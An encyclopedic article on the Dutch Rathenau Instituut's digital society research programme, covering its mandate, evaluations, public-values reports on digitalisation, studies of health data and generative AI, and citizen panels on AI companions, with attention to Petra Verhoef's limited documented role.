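# Petra Verhoef and the Rathenau Instituut's digital society programme: agenda and approach

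## The institute, its method and Petra Verhoef's role

The Rathenau Instituut is a Dutch public research institute in The Hague. It studies how science and technology affect society and shares its findings with parliament, ministries and the wider public. It has about sixty staff and, according to its *About us* page, works both on request and on its own initiative. The institute called its research strand on digitalisation and artificial intelligence "Digital Society" for some years and now calls it "Digitalisation". Petra Verhoef, a nutrition scientist by training, worked at the institute and co-wrote one of the programme's main reports, but the documented coordinators are other people.

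### Mandate, money and independence

The Dutch government founded the institute in 1986 as a technology assessment organisation known by the acronym NOTA. In 1994 it renamed the institute after Gerhart Rathenau, who had chaired an advisory group on the social consequences of microelectronics. That group had argued for technology assessment in 1980.

The institute's present legal basis is a 2009 decree of the Dutch education ministry (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap), the *Instellingbesluit Rathenau Instituut*. Under the decree, the institute has two tasks. The first is to contribute to public debate and political judgement on questions that arise from science and technology, including their ethical, social, cultural and legal sides, above all for the two chambers of the Dutch parliament and for the European Parliament. The digital programme is part of this task. The second,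 which dates from 2005, is to gather and explain data on how the Dutch science system works.

The institute is not a separate legal entity. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences manages it, employs its staff and represents it in court, and must guarantee that the institute decides independently on the content of its work. The Academy also appoints the director, with the agreement of the institute's board, and can withhold consent to the budget if it gives reasons. If the Academy and the institute disagree about independence, either can go to the education minister, who may appoint a mediator whose advice binds both.

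The same minister appoints the board, but on the board's own nomination. Before 2009 the Academy and the Scientific Council for Government Policy, a government advisory body, made the nominations; the ministry now only asks for their opinion. Members serve a four-year term and can serve one more. The minister can dismiss them early for serious reasons. The board adopts the work programme, which sets the research themes for a fixed period. The minister sends the programme to parliament with an opinion, and the board must explain each year what it did with that opinion. The minister can therefore comment on the agenda but has no formal power to rewrite it.

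Most of the money comes from the same ministry. The Rathenau Instituut's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), its annual report, puts income for 2025 at €7.14 million, of which €6.02 million was the basic grant and €1.10 million came from outside projects. The institute wants outside funding to stay at or below 20 per cent of the basic grant. In 2025 it reached 18 per cent, up from 14 the year before. (Measured against all income, the 2025 share is nearer 15.)

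Commissioned work is more likely to bring pressure, because most clients are ministries and other public bodies, and a ministry that pays for a study may well run the policy being studied. According to its self-evaluation for 2017 to 2022, the Rathenau Instituut bids for a commission only if the work fits its mission and expertise and it can publish freely. One recent case suggests that this rule has some effect in practice. The Dutch intelligence service AIVD asked for a study of how digital developments will change human interaction over the next ten years, and the institute advised lawmakers to limit the use of new data sources and clarify oversight of the intelligence services. This is only one case, however, and a client may still have framed the question even when the institute is free to publish.

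### How a technology assessment proceeds

Technology assessment is research and public dialogue on the social, ethical and legal effects of a technology, meant to inform political choices about it. It differs from safety testing, which measures how a particular AI model behaves, such as whether it helps a user build a weapon or evades the people who monitor it. Someone assessing the same model's effects on society would ask questions that remain open even if it passes every safety test: who uses it and for what, how the company earns money from it, who is responsible for harm, and whether existing law applies.

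The institute's work starts with choosing a subject. It reserves roughly 80 per cent of the research capacity it can plan for the work programme and keeps the rest for requests and current events. To draw up the programme, it talks to ministries, research bodies and civil society organisations, and for the 2023–2024 edition it also held focus groups with citizens. The Evaluatiecommissie Rathenau Instituut's *Evaluatie Rathenau Instituut 2017-2022* (2023), an outside evaluation, found that even people involved with the institute could not always tell how these conversations turn into priorities.

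Researchers then write a project plan, working backwards from the change they hope to bring about. They first describe that change, then what the intended readers should do with the result, and then the product itself. Next, they set out the research question and methods, followed by the limits of the project and the institute's role in it.

Much of the research consists of reading literature and interviewing experts, with workshops or focus groups where the subject requires them. A 2025 study of neurotechnology (devices that measure or influence brain activity) followed roughly the usual order. The researchers described the technology and its market, then the possible applications, then the short- and long-term opportunities and risks for public values. Finally, they surveyed the available policy instruments and presented options for policymakers.

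Some projects add a dialogue with citizens. The institute's dialogue on the digital future began in May 2024 and is due to end in May 2027. EPTA's *Digital Society Dialogue Program*, an entry in the project database of the European network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies, says the purpose is to get people to think about technologies before these noticeably affect their lives. In November 2025, for example, fifty people from the provinces of Friesland and Flevoland met for a day to discuss how digitalisation might help democracy. Such a meeting can bring up considerations that experts and politicians have overlooked, though it cannot show what the Dutch as a whole think. This happened when the institute talked with some 600 festival and fair visitors about research on embryo models. Politicians had mostly weighed protection of the embryo against scientific progress, while the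 visitors also cared about the purpose of the research and what the models would eventually be used for.

The chief scientist, the director and a colleague from outside the project read the draft before publication. Outside reviewers take part only occasionally. After publication, the team does its own evaluation.

The institute usually produces reports, but members of parliament have little time to read a hundred pages. For them it writes a Message to parliament (*Bericht aan het parlement*), a short advisory paper based on its existing research and usually sent before a debate. Two part-time liaison officers follow the parliamentary agenda, and the institute decides at a weekly meeting where a contribution might be useful. It also gives technical briefings and takes part in round-table discussions. Sometimes parliament takes the initiative. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemming brief Verzoek aan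 het Rathenau Instituut inzake een onderzoek naar algoritmen* (2025) records a House decision to request a study of algorithms and interference.

The institute says it is not part of any lobby for particular interests. Unlike a lobbyist, who starts from the outcome a client wants, it starts from a question and insists on publishing the answer. It does make recommendations, and after the neurotechnology study it urged the House to support protection of brain data at European level. The Evaluatiecommissie Rathenau Instituut found that an independent body may take a position, provided that the position serves no other interest and rests on good arguments. Some politicians complain that the institute's recommendations give them too little direction.

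The institute judges technologies by public values, which are things a society wants protected for everyone, such as privacy, autonomy, equality and democratic control. Its 2017 list also included security, human dignity and fair power relations. These values can conflict, for example when the police want data that citizens would rather keep private. An assessment can describe such a conflict but cannot resolve it by calculation.

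The evaluators wanted the concept worked out further, and so did the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf. In his reply, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2023), he wrote that the institute could do its job better with clearer definitions. The institute promised a programme on public values across all its themes.

### The digital theme in successive work programmes

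The name and focus of the digital research have shifted with almost every work programme.

| Period | Theme | Focus areas |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | Digitalisation | Human rights; artificial intelligence; the "internet of food, money, energy and mobility"; health data |
| 2019–2020 | Digital Society | Intelligent machines in practice; immersion in digital technology; digital security, human rights and international relations |
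| 2021–2022 | Digital Society | Having a say over digital technology; living together digitally; sustainable digitalisation |
| 2023–2024 | Digitalisation | Among others, public values and human rights in insecure times |
| 2025–2026 | Digitalisation | Towards humane digital technology; towards a new relationship with technology companies |

The last row lists the headings the institute's website uses for its recent digital projects. From the top of the table to the bottom, the focus shifts from particular technologies to control over them. The Rathenau Instituut describes the same shift across its research, saying that it used to start with a technology and ask what it meant for society, but now more often starts with a social problem and asks what technology could contribute.

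The Rathenau Instituut's older page on its digital theme, *Privacy and cybersecurity in a digital society*, started from the fading difference between online and offline life. By mid-2024 the institute was asking how to protect privacy and non-discrimination amid rising tension with Russia and China, and how police, intelligence services and the military should balance such values against new technical possibilities. *Work Programme 2025-2026* (2025), its current plan, quotes the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson as saying that whether new technology brings widespread prosperity is a matter of choice, which is close to the institute's founding idea of 1986.

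Writing a new programme every two years took time, and the evaluators doubted that it improved quality. The minister did not object to a longer cycle. The institute has since agreed with the ministry that its programme lines will run for six years, with a check every two years on whether they need adjusting.

### Verhoef and the programme's coordinators

Verhoef trained in nutritional epidemiology, the study of how diet relates to disease across populations, and did research at Wageningen, Harvard and Unilever before joining the Rathenau Instituut. She has since become general director of the Netherlands Nutrition Centre, which advises the Dutch public on food.

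Verhoef's documented link with the digital programme is a stocktaking report, *De stand van digitaal Nederland* by Kool, Hamer and colleagues (2021). Her name is the last of eleven on the title page, but the names after the first two are in alphabetical order, so her position does not indicate her share of the work. The sources consulted do not give her job title, theme or dates at the institute, or show that she coordinated the digital society programme.

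Linda Kool, the first author of the 2021 report, coordinates research within the Digital Society theme and focuses on emerging technologies such as AI, robotics and quantum computing, according to the Rathenau Instituut's *Linda Kool MSc MA* page. Mariëtte van Huijstee is theme coordinator within digitalisation, and her team studies the power and responsibilities of technology companies, according to the institute's *Dr. Mariëtte van Huijstee* page. Their division of labour seems to follow the two current headings in the table. Both women, but not Verhoef, also sat on the wider management team that met the evaluators in June 2023.

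### What the evaluators found

Every five years, an outside committee appointed by the education minister must evaluate the institute. The Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap reported in its response to the 2012 to 2016 evaluation that the committee was positive but saw considerable room for the institute to become better known in parliament. The latest evaluation covered 2017 to 2022, a year longer than usual because the institute's director, Melanie Peters, died in 2021. The committee, chaired by Simone Buitendijk, then head of the University of Leeds, judged the institute favourably on impact, quality, organisational health and efficiency, and called it unique, including by international standards.

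The evidence for that verdict is somewhat weaker than its tone suggests. The committee spent one day at the institute and interviewed five outsiders, one of them a former interim director. It kept the number low because the institute had already commissioned a reputation study from the consultancy Berenschot. Berenschot also supplied the committee's secretary. In that study, 474 of 5,861 newsletter subscribers completed the survey, and 19 people with closer ties to the institute took part in group or individual conversations. Neither group questioned the institute's independence. Most of these people already value its work, so the finding is reassuring but not a hard test.

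A small scientific review was more critical in places. Six experts assessed six reports and gave high marks for integrity and relevance. They also gave a few scores of 2 out of 5, mostly for clarity, where the researchers had not made plain whom they were writing for. One reviewer noted that the team had spoken mainly to experts.

The institute's own counts also fell towards the end of the period:

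| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports published | 25 | 14 | 10 |
| Mentions in official parliamentary papers | 532 | 584 | 256 |
| Parliamentary debates in which speakers used its work | 26 | 9 | 14 |

The change of director and the smaller number of reports probably account for part of this. The committee remarked that the institute had become less prominent and urged it to speak up more in public debate. But it didn't ask for more statistics. It preferred a qualitative account of impact because, in its view, nobody can trace a political decision directly to a report. This view is sensible, but it leaves claims of influence hard to check.

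The committee noted that the institute seemed rather distant from the European policy agenda, although much of the relevant law on digital technology is European. It also advised the institute to do less original research and more synthesis of other people's work. The institute replied that it wanted to keep room for original research, and Dijkgraaf left the balance between the two open for further discussion.

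Other advice led to quicker changes. The institute has replaced its single programme council with six advisory groups, each chaired by a board member and including outside "critical friends". It has also introduced a quality review every two years, in which outside scientists and users of its work judge a selection of its products.

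## The public values reports of 2017 to 2021 and parliament's response

The framework behind the programme's later reports goes back to a Senate motion. On 23 September 2014, Senator Gerkens and five colleagues tabled the motion about the Internet of Things, the growing network of everyday devices that collect and exchange data. They expected its effects to be social, legal and psychological as well as technical, and wanted the government to ask the Rathenau Instituut whether the Netherlands needed a committee to advise on the ethics of digitalisation. The interior ministry passed on the request at the end of 2015, and the institute published its answer in February 2017 as *Opwaarderen* (*Urgent Upgrade* in English).

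### Urgent Upgrade

In *Urgent Upgrade*, Kool, Timmer and colleagues (2017) studied robotics, the Internet of Things, biometrics, persuasive technology (software meant to change people's behaviour), digital platforms, virtual and augmented reality, big data and AI. They saw these as parts of one development, in which devices and software measure what people do, algorithms analyse the data, and the outcome immediately changes the service or the surroundings. A smart heating system, for example, learns its owners' habits and adjusts the temperature. A similar process can select people's news or direct police patrols.

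They grouped the resulting problems under seven public values: privacy, autonomy, safety and security, control over technology, human dignity, equality, and the balance of power. These headings are broad. Human dignity, for instance, covers unemployment and loss of skills as well as dehumanising treatment.

Police software that uses recorded offences to work out where extra officers should go puts the value of equal treatment at risk. Extra officers in an area see and record more offences. The software then uses those records to forecast more crime there, even if crime has not risen. As a result, residents of that area face more police attention than people elsewhere who behave in the same way.

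Kool and colleagues found that the Netherlands had fairly well-developed rules and supervision for privacy and security, but no comparable arrangements for the new questions about equality, autonomy and dignity. Data protection law is of limited help with these questions. Van Est and Gerritsen (2017) pointed out in *Human rights in the robot age*, the institute's other main report of that year, that it usually applies only to data that identify a person directly or indirectly. They were writing about profiling in general and did not discuss predictive policing, but the point seems to apply there too, since a forecast about a neighbourhood need not identify anyone.

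*Urgent Upgrade* lists five "blind spots". Ministries were slow to turn ethical questions into policy, fundamental rights lacked protection online, and supervisory bodies were too weak and consulted one another too little. Technology companies had no clear responsibilities for the effects of their products, and civil society and public debate offered too little opposition.

The Rathenau Instituut told the Senate that its worries were justified but that a committee was the wrong remedy. A committee could not close gaps that called for action by ministries, regulators and companies. Politicians might also refer difficult questions to it and wait. The institute added that its study had already covered much of the groundwork. This last reason is slightly awkward, because the institute was in effect advising on whether parliament needed another adviser in its own field.

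Instead, they proposed a working group across ministries, stronger supervisors, and a "Digitisation Agreement" in which government, companies and civil society would each record their commitments. They also wanted a national debate and regular debates on the subject in both chambers of parliament.

### Two proposed human rights

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe commissioned and paid for *Human rights in the robot age*. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, and its assembly consists of members of national parliaments. The assembly's culture and science committee wanted a background study for a report by the French politician Jean-Yves Le Déaut.

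Rinie van Est and Joost Gerritsen, assisted by Linda Kool, examined self-driving cars, care robots, electronic coaches, AI that sorts people into groups, AI in courts, and virtual and augmented reality. They concluded that existing human rights were a workable starting point but needed clarification, and they proposed two new rights.

One is the right not to be measured, analysed or coached, where coaching means using technology to influence a person's behaviour. They argue that politicians discuss each new form of tracking separately, weigh one person's privacy against security or economic benefit, and usually give privacy less weight. No single decision looks dramatic, but together the decisions leave people with few ways to escape observation. When Dutch consumers worried that shops were following them through their phones' Wi-Fi signals, for example, two cabinet members replied that people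 could turn their phones off.

The other is the right to meaningful human contact. Van Est and Gerritsen took the idea partly from the campaign to keep autonomous weapons under "meaningful human control". They also drew on research into solitary confinement and elderly care, which links a lack of human contact to poorer well-being. They thought robots might take over routine care tasks, but that people should be able to count on contact with other people where it is central, as in bringing up children.

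In the preface, the institute's director, Melanie Peters, argued for two "novel" human rights. In its recommendations, the institute was more cautious and only asked the Council of Europe to clarify how far the existing rights to privacy and family life already include them. Its main recommendation was a convention on human rights in the robot age, modelled on the Oviedo Convention of 1997, which protects human dignity in biomedicine and began with a call from the same assembly. The institute presented the new convention as a continuation of *Urgent Upgrade*.

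The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe unanimously adopted its recommendation *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* on 28 April 2017. The recommendation includes versions of both rights, but only as subjects for future guidelines. The first would let people refuse profiling, location tracking and manipulation by a "coach". The recommendation narrows the second, the right to human contact, to a choice between a person and a robot in the care of elderly and disabled people. The assembly did not call for a new convention.

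Peters herself read the first right rather narrowly. In an interview with Computable, a Dutch IT publication, she said people had a right not to be monitored. But she also praised a nightlife street in Eindhoven where the authorities combined video, sound and social media data to anticipate trouble, because nobody could recognise faces in the footage. Everyone there was still measured and analysed, so she seems to have applied the right mainly to identifiable individuals.

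### The cabinet's reply of March 2018

The House asked for a single response to both reports. The interior minister, Kajsa Ollongren, replied on behalf of five members of the cabinet in a letter to the Senate (*Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2018), dated 9 March 2018, thirteen months after *Urgent Upgrade*. The cabinet agreed that new technology could both strengthen and undermine public values, and credited the institute with being the first to relate technology to such a broad range of them. The cabinet's answers to the individual proposals were more mixed.

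| Proposal | Cabinet's answer |
|---|---|
| Working group across ministries | Accepted, with the interior ministry in the lead |
| Stronger supervisory bodies | Accepted for data protection: a planned budget increase of €5 million in 2018, rising to €7 million from 2019, which nearly doubled the authority's budget |
| National debate | Support for further dialogues, on more values than privacy alone |
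| Digitisation Agreement | No answer |
| Right not to be measured, analysed or coached | Existing law already covers it |
| Right to meaningful human contact | Passed to the Scientific Council for Government Policy |
| Convention on human rights in the robot age | No commitment, but continued work on policy instruments in the Council of Europe |

The sharpest disagreement was over whether the legal system was poorly prepared for big data, robots and AI. The cabinet did not accept this outright. It argued that human rights apply online as they do offline, and that their wording is open enough for lawmakers and judges to adapt them. It would not change the law without further research, but it conceded that the law might need adjustment and announced studies of algorithms and of AI.

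On the first proposed right, Ollongren pointed to the Dutch constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights, which limit state surveillance. In dealings with companies, people could rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law about to take effect. It requires companies to inform people and often to ask for their consent.

This is a reasonable answer to the claim that a right is missing, but it answers the argument about accumulation less well, because each form of tracking can follow the rules while the total amount keeps growing. People also have to notice that an algorithm has treated them differently before they can object, and van Est and Gerritsen had argued that people often can't notice. But their own proposal was incomplete. States need censuses and other data to govern, so a right not to be measured would need exceptions, which they did not draw up.

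The cabinet was more sympathetic to the second right. It called human contact a public value "with human rights characteristics" and agreed that robots should improve human relationships, not replace them. It saw the right as partly recognised in the GDPR, which entitles people to human intervention when an automated decision seriously affects them. But that safeguard applies to decisions, so it would not help a nursing home resident who sees a robot more often than a nurse.

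### What was still missing in mid-2018

Kool, Dujso and van Est (2018), in *Directed digitalisation*, reviewed developments between January 2017 and June 2018 to see what had come of the institute's advice, relying mainly on published documents. They found that the system had improved. On privacy and security, the government had moved from making policy to carrying it out. Algorithms, the protection of democracy and a fair data economy had reached the political agenda but had not yet led to concrete measures. Facial recognition, virtual and augmented reality, and the possible health effects of digital technology were hardly on the agenda.

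Kool and colleagues wrote that government and others had started to act on the message of *Urgent Upgrade*. Some of the improvement was due to the GDPR, which the EU had adopted in April 2016, ten months before the institute published its report. Dutch organisations had to comply by May 2018, and progress was greatest in privacy, where this legal pressure was strongest. The working group across ministries is better evidence of the institute's influence, because the cabinet set it up in direct reply to the report and gave it the task the institute had described.

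The main thing still missing was an integrated vision. In June 2018, the cabinet published a national digitalisation strategy that treated digitalisation as a transition of the whole society. The Rathenau Instituut welcomed this, but saw many separate initiatives and little connection between innovation policy and social problems. Public values tended to come up at the end of an innovation process, when the technology already existed. The institute wanted innovation to start from these values, for example in healthcare and energy. It repeated the calls for stronger supervisors and an overarching agenda, asked companies to anticipate the social effects of their products, and urged the government to involve citizens in decisions about technology.

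### How the House reorganised itself

*Urgent Upgrade* had asked for regular parliamentary debates, but the House was not well organised to hold them. Each of its standing committees covers one policy field, and digitalisation cuts across all of them. On 8 October 2019, for instance, the cabinet sent the House three letters about AI, and three committees, each with its own spokespeople, dealt with them separately.

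By then, the House had decided to examine its own working methods. In June 2019, it adopted a motion by the MP Kees Verhoeven and others that called for an inquiry, and in July it set up a temporary committee on the digital future, with seven members and Kathalijne Buitenweg as chair. The committee asked the institute how other parliaments handled the subject. The institute's researchers first used documents to compare ten countries, then studied Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and Norway through interviews and visits.

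*Update vereist* (2020), the final report of the Tweede Kamer's temporary committee, found that parliaments can strengthen their committees, educate individual members or expand their staff. British committees run extensive inquiries of their own. In Norway, six MPs from five parties organise informal meetings on new technology for their colleagues five times a year. The German, British and American parliaments have research offices for science and technology, whereas the Tweede Kamer has none and relies on outside bodies such as the Rathenau Instituut.

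The most instructive case was the German Bundestag, which already had a standing committee on digital policy. That committee did not quite fulfil its role. It dealt with four of the fourteen ministries, while committees that matched a single ministry had more status and more often led on important bills. The digital committee's members did learn a great deal, which they used to brief colleagues in their own parties.

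The temporary committee nevertheless recommended a standing committee on Digital Affairs in May 2020. The new committee would follow whichever minister was responsible for digitalisation. If several ministers shared the task, the House would choose one as its main counterpart. This looks like a direct response to the German problem, although the members did not say so. The new committee would also draw up a yearly knowledge agenda, support other committees and follow EU legislation at an early stage. The House had set up the committee by the time the institute took stock of digitalisation in 2021.

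The institute deserves some of the credit for this, but probably not the largest share. MPs had started the inquiry themselves, and the finding that debate was fragmented came mostly from two university studies. Researchers at Radboud University analysed parliamentary debates from 2009 to 2019 and found that MPs more often asked the cabinet for plans and studies than pushed for regulation. A team at Utrecht University studied individual cases and found, for example, that when the House discussed cameras that read number plates, the parties argued about how long the police could keep the data and neglected whether the technology was desirable.

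The committee also used work by the Netherlands Court of Audit and by Waag, an Amsterdam organisation concerned with technology and society. It held round tables with regulators, companies, local authorities and campaigners, and spoke to the European commissioner Margrethe Vestager. The Tweede Kamer's summary describes the institute's comparison as a range of options, with mixed evidence on the one the members chose. The institute probably contributed most by showing which forms existed and what could go wrong with them.

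The committee also took its division of technology into physical, biological and social domains from the institute's earlier report *Urgent Upgrade*, and institute researchers were among the first people it spoke to. In 2021, Kool and colleagues at the institute wrote only that it had been closely involved in the period before the House created the new committee.

### The State of Digital Netherlands

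Verhoef co-wrote *De stand van digitaal Nederland* (The State of Digital Netherlands), a 2021 stocktaking report for the new committee and the next cabinet. The report divides the subject into eight domains and sets out the political choices in each. A successor followed in 2026.

| Domain | One of the open questions |
|---|---|
| Inclusive digital democracy | How far should platforms' responsibility for disinformation go? |
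| Fair data economy | What duties do platforms need, beyond more competition? |
| Robust digital infrastructure | How much may better security cost? |
| Proper digital government | Do the benefits of government algorithms outweigh their social costs? |
| Sustainable digitalisation | How can data from cars and thermostats serve the energy transition? |
| High-quality digital education | What do digital teaching tools do to equal opportunity? |
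| Responsible sharing of medical data | How can patients stay protected as more companies take part? |
| Trustworthy immersive technology | What rules do virtual reality and speech technology need? |

The verdict was harsher than in 2018. Ethical codes, data-sharing agreements and laws in preparation were still too weak or too easy to ignore. Self-regulation had done too little against disinformation, and digital networks were hardly any safer. Schools, hospitals and public authorities had come to depend on large technology companies that could change their terms at will. The childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authorities wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, had badly damaged trust in government systems.

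Kool and colleagues offered two explanations for the lack of progress. The first was that discussion of public values had narrowed to technical checks on data protection, security and bias. Software that adapts lessons to each pupil may pass these checks and still change how teachers teach, or mainly help children who are already doing well. The second was that policymakers overestimated the benefits. In 2021, Kool and colleagues saw no proof that AI could predict who would do well in a job or commit fraud, and they asked why anyone should accept the risks of such systems without that proof.

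Their three priorities follow from this. First, they wanted strong legal frameworks, with supervisors who could enforce them. They saw an opportunity in the EU laws then under negotiation but thought the drafts had gaps. Under the proposed AI Act, for example, the maker of a deepfake would have to disclose that it was fake, but disclosure does little to help someone whose face appears in a fabricated nude image.

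The second was critical debate in parliament about what digital systems should achieve and whether they achieve it. Because the police could base their crime prediction system on existing general laws, parliament never had to judge whether that system was lawful and workable. The authors wanted important systems to have a legal basis that parliament could examine, and parliament to evaluate them again after their introduction.

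The third priority was to give citizens and professionals a say. Teachers, nurses and police officers know where a new system will fail in practice, but developers often consult them too late. A school that wants to buy teaching software should know what results to expect, what to agree with the supplier and whether the school has enough power to enforce that agreement.

The report is openly a compilation of the institute's earlier work. This gives it breadth and made it possible to see that dependence on large technology companies had become a problem in all eight domains. But the report adds little independent evidence. When it agrees with *Urgent Upgrade* or a later study by the institute, the same organisation is often drawing on the same research. The report also has no common measure for comparing the domains or tracking them over time. Its claim that self-regulation on disinformation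 had failed rests on the agreement of "many parties". One of its illustrations of poor security is the Dutch military intelligence service's advice in December 2020 to leave phones and tablets out of confidential meetings.

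## Assessments of health data, generative AI and AI companions

The reports of 2017 to 2021 dealt with digitalisation as a whole, but much of the institute's work is narrower. It assessed services for sharing health data in 2019 and generative AI in 2023. Since 2024 it has also been asking citizens about their digital future, including chatbots that act as friends or partners.

### Health at the Centre

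In January 2019 the Rathenau Instituut published *Gezondheid centraal* (*Health at the Centre*) as a long report and a short Message to parliament. It covered digital services through which people share health data with care providers, companies, researchers and one another. Patients who managed their own data were commonly expected to gain more control over their care. The institute asked whether they would, whether they would get better advice, and whether it was desirable to make citizens responsible for ever more data.

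According to SmartHealth, a Dutch website on digital healthcare, project leader Maartje Niezen and her colleagues studied eleven cases between October 2017 and October 2018. They also interviewed experts and people in the field and held a workshop with them. It is uncertain whether Petra Verhoef took part, because the message has no author names and SmartHealth mentions only Niezen and unnamed colleagues.

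| Type of service | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Online portals in mental healthcare | Patients, professionals and sometimes relatives used them to make decisions together, alternating with face-to-face care |
| Lifestyle and medical apps | The quality of measurements and advice varied widely; MS Sherpa, a promising app for people with multiple sclerosis, was still in its test phase |
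| Personal health environments (digital vaults for a person's own records) | None yet had the label of MedMij, the Dutch certification body; the two already in use came from care providers and served regional cooperation |
| Citizen platforms (collective databases) | PatientsLikeMe, where patients exchange experiences, earned its money by selling their data |

Most of the services that worked were narrow in scope. Portals and apps benefited some people with chronic illnesses when care providers had helped develop them for a specific kind of care and scientists had tested the advice. Data sharing worked best within a region, where GPs, pharmacists and hospitals were already in frequent contact. They needed reliable data and a meaningful analysis that led to better care, rather than as much data as possible.

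Larger systems had other problems. Care professionals and scientists worried that mixing data of varying quality from different sources makes it unclear how far anyone can trust the result. Data also leak through the least protected party in the chain, which is often the patient but can be a professional or a platform. A company that combines these data with other sources can build a profile that affects someone's job, mortgage or benefits. Niezen gave the example of an employer who knows that an employee is pregnant before she wants to tell anyone.

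The institute also drew on its earlier studies, which had found that large public projects stalled when they tried to standardise many services for many users at once, and that platforms linking as much data as possible weakened their users' position. Worries about privacy and unclear responsibilities had already stopped a national electronic patient record in the Netherlands.

Sharing health data affects more than privacy. It is formally voluntary, but refusing becomes harder as apps and portals become part of normal life. People may also feel that they are to blame for their own poor health. Those who lack digital skills, or who prefer to see a doctor, risk getting worse care.

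Eleven cases can show that small services sometimes work, but not that they work because they are small. The good examples were also the ones that closely involved care professionals, which may matter more than size. A regional system is also of little use to a patient who falls ill on the other side of the country, a drawback the institute did not discuss in its message.

The institute told parliament that the government should stop promoting as much data sharing as possible, and should spread good examples and supervise services that broke their promises. It proposed a form of "patient confidentiality" for data not covered by doctors' professional secrecy, a code of conduct for developers that also covered AI, and a body or fund where citizens could get guidance and, if something went wrong, redress. It also wanted fewer links between professional care and commercial products that collect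 health data automatically. It repeated the two human rights it had proposed in 2017, which in healthcare meant good care and equal access for people who do not want to receive care digitally.

### Generative AI since 2023

The interior ministry later asked for a quick study of generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request. The institute published it in Dutch in December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT launched, and in English the following March as the *Rathenau Scan* (2024). The researchers used the usual mix of literature, workshops and interviews to examine what the technology could do and might later do, and what this meant for public values and policy. Their examples were ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which Google has since renamed, so the scan is now out of date as a guide to what AI can do.

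At the time, experts were publicly debating whether AI threatens humanity's survival. In its summary, the institute reported that some experts thought so, while others found this exaggerated or pointed to important short-term risks such as prejudice and incorrect output. It did not choose between them, and a short study could hardly have settled the matter. But the two camps are less opposed than this makes them look, because someone can worry about both biased output now and much more powerful systems later.

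By March 2025 the Rathenau Instituut was asking for specific changes in the law. Its *De opmars van manipulatie en hyperpersonalisatie* (2025) is a Message to parliament for a debate on digital fundamental rights in the House committee on Digital Affairs. It covers generative AI together with immersive technology, such as virtual reality headsets and glasses that project images onto the real world. The institute saw risks to self-determination, mental privacy, equal treatment, democracy and sustainability.

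The institute described two trends. One is hyperpersonalisation, in which a system uses data about individuals to adapt what they see online or around them. A headset can record hand movements and pupil reflexes, and software can use these to infer feelings, preferences or even a physical condition. Online tracking is an old problem, but the institute expected these technologies to make it easier and more intimate. The other trend is manipulation. Generative AI can imitate a person's voice, appearance or style of work so well that others cannot tell the difference, which helps people make fake nude images and misleading political videos.

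The GDPR gives biometric data special protection only if an organisation uses them to identify someone or verify an identity. A company that records pupil reflexes to learn what excites the wearer of a headset may therefore avoid the stricter rules. The institute suggested defining biometric data to cover physical and behavioural data whatever they are used for, and banning outright the processing of some types, such as pupil reflexes and brain data.

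The bans are probably the more important half of this proposal. Under the GDPR, organisations may process specially protected data if the person explicitly consents. Yet the institute considers informed consent almost impossible for these technologies, because users do not know what their pupils reveal and cannot control them. A wider definition would still allow organisations to rely on such consent. It might also cover fairly harmless products, such as games that players control by moving, and the institute did not say where the limit would be.

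The institute's other options ranged from better public information to a ban on immersive technology in certain public spaces, so that people continue to share the same surroundings. It wanted parliament to check whether the AI Act needed additions such as yearly independent assessments or a licensing system, and to make sure that supervisors had enough money and expertise. The GDPR generally doesn't protect the data of the dead, so the institute proposed a "data codicil" in which people record what may happen to their data after they die. Many of these options require European legislation, so Dutch MPs can do little more than ask ministers to raise them in Brussels. The first option was for parliament and government to learn more about new technology, and the institute offered to help with this.

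More recently, the institute has studied generative AI in research as part of its work on the science system. For *AI in de wetenschap 5* (Rathenau Instituut, October 2026), it spoke to ten mathematicians and physicists about their use of AI and observed that even the theoretical sciences seemed to be in upheaval. The following month, Monterie (2026) reported in *Diepe verdeeldheid over generatieve ai in de wetenschap* on a larger study in which the institute found Dutch experts sharply divided over the role generative AI should have in science. The researchers urged everyone involved to quickly make choices together.

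### Asking citizens about AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant. Replika, for example, offers romantic partners, and Friend is a pendant that listens to its wearer all day and comments on what happens. "Grief bots" use a dead person's photos, messages and recordings to imitate them. Users of these products have a relationship with the machine itself, rather than with other people as on social media.

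AI companions came up in the first part of the institute's dialogue programme on the digital future. The interior ministry requested the programme and, according to EPTA's *Multi-year dialogue programme on the digital society*, also funds it. The three themes are social relationships, democratic society and the living environment. The institute visits four different provinces for each theme, covering all twelve by the end.

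For its work on social relationships, the Rathenau Instituut held two one-day citizen panels of 48 people each, in Groningen in November 2024 and in Rotterdam in February 2025. According to the institute's *Methodologie bij het rapport 'Hoeveel pixels is een knuffel?'* (2026), the research agency Motivaction recruited people from its own database and, where necessary, through social media. Candidates answered questions about their politics, their use of technology and their view of the future. Because people with different backgrounds do not necessarily have different opinions, Motivaction put together a group that varied in these respects as well as in age and place of residence.

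The participants sat at six tables of eight, each with a discussion leader from the institute. They first talked about what they valued in love, friendship, family life and saying goodbye to the dead, without any mention of technology. Next, they walked through a small exhibition of existing, emerging and fictional products, where they could ask a chatbot for relationship advice. They then reconsidered their values and discussed which future they wanted and who should do what to achieve it.

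There were also fourteen shorter local sessions, for example in schools, a library, a church community and a neighbourhood centre, and with people who have a mild intellectual disability. In *Hoeveel pixels is een knuffel?* (*How Many Pixels Is a Hug?*, June 2026), the Rathenau Instituut puts attendance at these sessions at about 130, but the numbers on its own map add up to at least 194, including 133 secondary school pupils. On that count, nearly half of all participants, including those on the panels, were at school.

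Participants generally welcomed technology that helps people stay in touch. Some hoped to visit friends as a hologram once they could no longer travel. Participants were also open to machines that support someone's social life, such as a virtual reality programme for practising difficult conversations. They would accept a chatbot as a therapist only for a limited time, under professional supervision and according to proven guidelines.

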